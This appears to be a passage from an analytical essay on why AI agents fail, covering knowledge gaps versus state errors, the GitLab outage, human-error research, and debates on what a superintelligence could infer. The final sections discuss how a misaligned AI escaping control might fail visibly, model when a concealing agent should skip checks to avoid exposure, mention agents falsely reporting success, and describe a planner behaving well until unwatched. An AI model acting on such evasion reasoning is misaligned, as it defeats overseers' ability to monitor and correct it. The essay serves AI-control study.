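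Claude Sonnet 5 was also better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at recognising when its knowledge was not the problem. When a correct call timed out at random, Sonnet 5 immediately retried it 72% of the time, compared with 18% for Sonnet 4.5. Retrying matters because an agent that gives up on a correct rule after one timeout loses knowledge it already had.

### Why the mix of failures can mislead

As models improve, a type of error can become rarer while making up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose an old agent fails 400 of 1,000 tasks, 300 because of state errors and 100 because of knowledge gaps. A new agent fails 100 of them, 50 for each reason. The share of failures caused by knowledge gaps has doubled from 25% to 50%, even though knowledge gaps now cause failure on 5% of tasks instead of 10%.

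The same thing happened on a small scale when Song and colleagues improved the tools in their file-management tasks. GPT-4.1's failures to follow the user's instructions fell from 7 to 6, but their share of all failures rose from 54% to 60% because other failures fell faster.

Sometimes the rate does rise, because an agent that gets past one problem goes far enough to encounter another. In the retail tasks, better tools reduced GPT-4.1's total failures from 11 to 5, but its failures to follow instructions rose from none to three, probably because the runs had previously failed before those errors could occur.

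Persistence can have a similar effect on state errors. After tool names changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an outdated name an average of 2.4 times per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 2.3 times. With all the difficulties combined, Claude Sonnet 5 solved more than twice as many tasks but made 5.3 of these calls per task, compared with 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that it kept trying. Across the tests with meaningless names, Claude Sonnet 5 ended the episode early in only 2.5% of its failures, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

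People also give stronger agents longer tasks, which changes the mix of errors again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, and found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. If a company's new agent has more memory failures than its old one, the reason may be that the company is giving it longer tasks.

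Rakhsha and colleagues found that larger models tend to gain more from state help. This finding needs the same care, because they gave the larger models longer tasks to equalise success rates. The larger models could still be making fewer state errors per step. To tell whether a kind of error is becoming rarer, researchers need to run old and new models on the same tasks and count the errors per task and per step.

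## Which kind of error shows the limits of a capable planner

A capable planner draws sound conclusions from everything it has observed and chooses good actions, but it doesn't know everything. It would avoid many of the failures in the earlier sections. For example, it would not mistake `sudo: not found` for a lack of permission, or send a password to a chat window that still showed the wrong name. Better reasoning would not prevent the errors it still made. People can reasonably disagree about whether those errors are mostly knowledge gaps, mostly state errors, or a mixture that neither label captures.

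### The case for missing facts

On one view, missing knowledge is the real limit on a capable planner, because state errors are avoidable. An agent that loses track of a folder usually had the evidence of where it was or could have got it with one command, so a better agent would not make the error. But no agent can work out some missing facts by reasoning alone. In the laboratory example, everything the agent has read may be consistent with the compound decomposing at 100 °C and also with it surviving to 120 °C.

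The belief update shows why thinking doesn't help here. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two hypotheses about the compound, and o everything the agent has seen:

P(h₁ | o) / P(h₂ | o) = [P(o | h₁) / P(o | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both hypotheses predict o equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. To change them, the agent needs a new observation that the two hypotheses predict differently, and here it has to heat a sample to get one.

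The computational physicist who writes as titotal gives an example from gravity. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. A video of the apples therefore looks the same whether or not they attract each other. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction with a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. No one could have done that experiment by accident, and more reasoning about apples could not have replaced it.

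The reply is that the argument applies to only some knowledge gaps, and equally well to some state errors. An agent can look up what `cp` does, but it cannot work out by reasoning that a clean-up program has deleted a folder since it last checked.

Deliberate concealment can make a state error unavoidable even for an agent that checks constantly. Suppose a security team sets up a decoy server that answers every command exactly as the real one would. Then P(o | real) equals P(o | decoy) for every observation the agent can make, so no observation changes the odds it assigns to being on the real server. Decoys are rarely that good in practice, but the agent still can't tell which server it is on until it finds a difference.

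### The case for a changing world

The opposite view is based on the fact that an environment's state changes while its rules stay the same. Song and Cai argue that reflection can't reliably correct an outdated belief, because the evidence is in the environment and the agent must use a step to get it.

Chattopadhayay and Halder blame agents' failures under partial observation on a missing belief tracker, not on shallow reasoning. In the standard model, a correct belief is a "sufficient statistic" of the history, which means it keeps everything from the past that matters for choosing the next action. An agent with such a belief could discard the history, but a language-model agent can't.

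Keeping a correct belief would not make planning easy either. Forty files, each locked or unlocked, have 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about a trillion. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite two results on computing the best plan in a POMDP. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so there is very probably no fast method that works in every case. With no limit on steps, it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Both results assume that the agent knows all the rules, so the problem would be just as hard if every knowledge gap were filled.

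But these are worst cases, and an agent rarely needs the best possible plan. If the forty locks change independently, the agent can track them with forty separate probabilities. It can also list the files again, or ask a colleague to leave them alone for an hour. Stronger models already make fewer state errors per step. Missing facts also can't always be looked up. An unwritten company rule is in no manual, and an agent that doesn't suspect the rule exists won't ask about it.

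### Where the evidence is

Both arguments work only for some of the errors they are meant to cover, and in each case what decides it is whether the agent had seen the evidence, could have got it, or had no way to get it in time. Both kinds of error occur in each situation:

| Evidence | State error | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Already seen | Sending a password to the person whose name is on the screen | Using an old field name when the tool definition lists the new one |
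| Within reach | Building a website in the wrong directory when `pwd` would show the location | Overwriting a page when the manual explains `cp` |
| Out of reach | Writing to a folder that another program deleted a moment ago | Overheating the only sample of a compound nobody has tested |

By definition, a capable planner doesn't make the errors in the first row. It makes those in the second row only when checking doesn't seem worthwhile or when it doesn't think to check. It can't avoid those in the third row by reasoning, but it can choose actions that do little harm if its belief is false, such as moving old files aside instead of deleting them.

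This division is better than the one between states and facts for judging how far good reasoning can take an agent, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that its boundaries move, because what an agent can find out depends on its tools, permissions and deadline. Cavendish's balance, for example, made it possible to measure the attraction between small objects. The second is that the rows depend partly on the columns, because an agent that has never heard of junctions has no reason to look for them.

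### When a check is worth its cost

When evidence is within reach, the agent has to decide whether to get it. The rule for looking up a fact applies to any check. If the agent's belief has a probability p of being wrong, acting on a wrong belief costs L and the check costs c, the agent should check when

p · L > c

If there is a 1% chance that the agent is wrong and an error would destroy ten hours of work, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 hours, or six minutes. Any check that takes less than six minutes is worth doing. Listing a folder takes about a second, so with ten hours at stake an agent should skip it only if it is more than 99.997% sure.

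The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The check always reveals the error, and in time to prevent the whole loss. If it finds only half of all errors, and finding one saves only half the work, the six minutes shrink to 90 seconds.
- Nothing changes between the check and the action. If a clean-up program has a 1% chance of deleting the folder each minute, a one-second gap still leaves a risk of about 0.017%. With ten hours at stake, that costs six seconds on average, and listing the folder again can't remove it. A command that creates the folder if it is missing can.
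- The agent cares only about the average outcome. A user who can't afford to lose the ten hours at all should accept longer checks.
- The check itself does no damage and gives nothing away.
- The agent has the right value for p. If it puts the risk at 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, it will reject any check longer than 3.6 seconds.

The last assumption causes the most trouble in practice, because agents are often confident in their false beliefs. Harness builders can require a check before any irreversible action, however sure the agent is.

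### The wrong database server

Skilled people make the same errors, sometimes several in one evening. GitLab hosts software projects, and its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer deleted the company's main database. GitLab.com ran on a primary database server and a secondary that held a continuously updated copy. Heavy load had broken the copying. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and run `pg_basebackup`, which copies the database from the primary.

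The program waits in silence until the primary starts sending data, so it was behaving normally when it printed nothing useful and appeared to hang. The engineers, who didn't know this, raised a limit on connections, fixed another setting that then kept the database from restarting, and traced the program's activity, but nothing changed. One engineer began to suspect that the earlier attempts had left files in the folder. The silent wait wasn't clearly described in GitLab's internal guides or the official documentation, and a colleague who knew about it wasn't there.

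At about 23:30 the engineer emptied the folder again, believing the session was on the secondary when it was actually on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

The company then found that it had no usable regular backups. Its backup program was meant for an older version of the database and had been stopping with an error, and the backup folder was empty. The receiving mail server had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered because an engineer had happened to copy the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

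The second deletion happened because of a knowledge gap, and it happened on the wrong machine because of a state error. Neither would have done much harm without another state error, the company's long-standing belief that its backups worked. At least the two state errors could have been caught by checking, since the servers' addresses began with `db1` and `db2` and anyone could have opened the backup folder. Under the checking rule, even an engineer who was 99.9% sure of being on the secondary should have spent up to about 65 seconds confirming it, counting only the 18 hours of downtime as harm.

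GitLab's remedies were mostly meant to make evidence harder to miss. It planned to change the command prompt to show more clearly which machine a person was using, to monitor the backups, and to test regularly that it could restore them. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that an alias for the deletion command protects against only one of many ways to lose data.

### Slips and mistakes

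Psychologists who study human error draw a related distinction between slips and mistakes. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of its examples, a driver means to stop at the fish shop on the way home but follows the usual route and arrives without any fish. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was inadequate.

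In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, but one who applies the wrong formula for a kidney patient's dose has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney patients need a different dose has made a knowledge-based mistake, which corresponds closely to a knowledge gap.

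The closest match to a state error is what Norman calls a mode error, in which a person misjudges the situation and does something that would have suited the situation they had in mind. He mentions an experimental text editor with separate modes for typing text and giving commands. A user who typed the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, along with the usual means of undoing the damage. Slips in general are a poor match for state errors, since the driver without fish, for example, had no false belief about the road.

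Norman counts mode errors as slips. But one can also say that the GitLab engineer ran the intended command in the intended window, following a plan that was wrong about which server the window controlled. That would make the error a mistake. A state error can therefore be either a slip or a mistake, depending on how finely one describes the intention.

The human evidence also suggests that skill doesn't eliminate state errors. Reason points out that skill lets people act without attending to each step, which exposes them to slips. After an interruption in a familiar task, a person may believe they are further along than they are and leave out a step. Someone in the shower may not remember whether they have used shampoo, and by then any visible evidence has rinsed away. Agents don't have human attention, but Xu and colleagues saw something similar when agents with experience of a service mostly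 stopped reading its documentation.

People catch many slips immediately. Because a person can start a slip and then stop it, Norman infers that one mechanism selects actions and a separate one monitors behaviour. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason writes that mistakes are much harder to detect and can go unnoticed for long periods. The GitLab incident fits this pattern. The engineer realised within seconds that it was the wrong server, but nobody noticed the faulty backups until someone needed one.

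If more capable agents follow the same pattern as people, they will make fewer obvious blunders, and their remaining errors will take longer to find. This is only an analogy, though. A person who wipes the wrong server usually knows at once what they meant to do, but an agent may not have as clear an intention to compare with the result.

### How much can intelligence get from little data?

Since long before language-model agents existed, people who write about AI risk have disagreed about what a capable planner can know without being told. Some of them fear a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If intelligence can make up for missing evidence, such a system might carry out a complicated plan correctly at its first attempt. Otherwise it would have to experiment, and others might notice.

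The best-known argument for the first possibility is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where people are much more intelligent than we are, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After about four million bits the message stops, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. The messages are frames of a film from another universe. By the third frame, humanity has a good theory of that universe's physics.

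Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He grants that there is a limit, since one extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and an observer can't use a bit to learn about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he puts the limit far above anything people achieve. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

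titotal wrote a long reply to that sentence. The first few frames teach an observer a great deal, but the returns fall quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 didn't. The video also favours the wrong theory. Two falling apples of different weights accelerate downward at the same rate and not towards each other. To explain this by gravity, the observer has to assume an enormous unseen mass somewhere below the picture, when it would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally. The evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which no webcam pointed at an apple will record.

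In the reply, titotal also shows the reader pictures of an apple and of grass, asks how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an observer who deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal attacks a stronger reading and admits that other readings are possible. Both accept that the available evidence limits what an AI can infer. titotal also concedes that a real AI would be far less constrained than one with only two pictures. An AI that has read most of the internet already has the results of Cavendish's experiment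 and the measurements of Mercury's orbit. So the dispute matters mainly for facts that aren't written down anywhere, such as how a particular company works or whether an untried chemical process will succeed.

The end of *That Alien Message* depends on facts of that kind. The humans learn that slower and duller beings are running their universe as a simulation. They pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' network, read some of their physics papers, and trick somebody into mixing vials that start to build tiny machines. The machines work the first time, and the aliens never suspect anything. Even in the story, the planners need the results of other people's experiments, but the story assumes that the papers establish every fact the machines depend on. titotal's objection applies fully to that step, because a fact the papers don't establish could ruin the vials however clever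 the planners were.

### Limits outside the planner

Other authors look for limits in the world itself. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Forecasts of the weather become useless after about ten days. The article belongs to an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group, which also published *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks:

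5¹² ≈ 244 million

Better measurement helps little. Someone who could launch the ball a million times more precisely would gain fewer than nine bounces, since 5⁹ is about two million.

This case counts against the view that missing facts are the only real limit. The forecaster may know every rule of pinball and still be unable to predict where the ball will be. This uncertainty about the state comes from the prediction step of the belief update. Looking at the table shows where the ball is now, but the forecast immediately starts to lose accuracy again.

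Heninger and Johnson suggest that some human behaviour may be unpredictable in this way, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people. A companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), argues that chaos makes it very implausible that an AI could say something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so set off a long chain of events that it has foreseen.

Critics accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that this protects anyone from a superintelligent AI. According to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, the same argument would rule out successful human planning, yet people live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. Showing that chaos would stop an AI would require showing that humanity has already found nearly everything predictable in the world. Some chaotic systems can also be controlled. A double pendulum, which normally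 swings erratically, stays upright if it vibrates fast enough. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader notes that a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where it becomes unpredictable. Another says that a sensible planner would make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

This is a good reply to the claim that a planner must foresee everything, but another commenter points out that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wants once the controller loses contact with it. A plan that relies on constant correction therefore needs constant observation and action, each of which gives somebody a chance to notice.

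In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the limits lie in society. In their view, power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and intelligence alone doesn't provide it. Much of what organisations know has never been written down, so a model can't read it. New knowledge about people and medicines requires experiments on people, which societies won't allow anyone to speed up without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

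In the terms used here, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly describing private facts and facts that nobody knows yet. Their examples show how much the limit varies. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. The limit is weakest for plans that attack or misuse software, because an AI can rehearse them inside a computer, much as AlphaZero practiced chess. Plans that depend on how a hospital's staff will react are more like driving.

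The two authors find the location of these limits reassuring. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later summary, stresses that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since an agent that lacks a company's unwritten knowledge today may acquire it by working there for a year.

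### What today's blunders predict

The record of agents' errors gives some reason to expect that if a misaligned AI tried to gain power or escape its developers' control, its first attempts would fail visibly. Agents today wipe databases, build things in the wrong place and attack real systems that they may have mistaken for simulations. A system only somewhat better than these would probably get something wrong in a long plan, and the plan would depend on facts it had never been able to test.

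That inference has a weakness, because the evidence needed to avoid most of today's blunders was available to the agent. Often the agent had already seen something that contradicted its error, and a more capable agent should stop making errors of this kind. A misaligned planner good enough to be dangerous would mostly fail for other reasons, such as a monitor it didn't know about or a person who behaved unexpectedly, and the current record is little help in estimating how often that would happen.

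Whether anyone sees the failure is a separate question. These are four possibilities:

| Who notices | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and other people | An agent deletes a live project and reports that it has broken something |
| Only other people | An agent believes it has sent a payment, and someone finds that it never arrived |
| Only the agent | An agent tries an old password, fails and gives up, and nobody reads the login records |
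| Nobody, for a while | A backup fails every night and the warnings go nowhere |

Published incidents come almost entirely from the first two rows, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it, so they can't be used to estimate what share of failures are visible. In many of these incidents, the agent also told the user what had happened, which a misaligned agent would have reason not to do. Agents often report success after failing, even when they aren't trying to deceive, and the first visible sign of trouble may come several steps after the decisive error.

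A simple calculation shows why the visible share matters more than the overall failure rate. Suppose an agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or fails visibly, at which point people stop it. Each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, fails visibly with probability v, and otherwise fails unseen. The chance that people get a warning before it succeeds is

v / (v + s)

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts succeed and 30% fail visibly. The chance of a warning is then 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. Now suppose the agent learns to test its beliefs quietly, for example by reading a file before trying to change it. It still succeeds in 10% of attempts, but only 5% now fail visibly. The chance of a warning falls to 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%, even though the agent still fails as often.

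Quiet checks are not always available, however. The checking rule assumed that a check gives nothing away, and for an agent that is hiding its intentions this may be false. A request to see which monitoring programs are running may itself look suspicious. If a check has probability d of exposing the agent, and exposure costs it D, the check pays only when

p · L > c + d · D

If exposure is as bad for the agent as the failure of its plan (D = L), and checking has almost no other downside, the agent gains from checking only when p is greater than d. With a 2% chance of exposure, it should not check any belief it thinks is at least 98% likely to be true. It will then sometimes act on a false belief that an honest agent in the same position would have corrected.

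Developers can influence both sides of this rule. They can raise d by recording what an agent reads as well as what it changes, and by keeping the record where the agent can't edit it. They can also use decoys and undisclosed monitors so that the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching. These measures make a visible failure more likely if the agent acts. But a capable planner that knows it can't tell whether it is being watched may decide to wait and behave well until it can, in which case no one would see an early failure.
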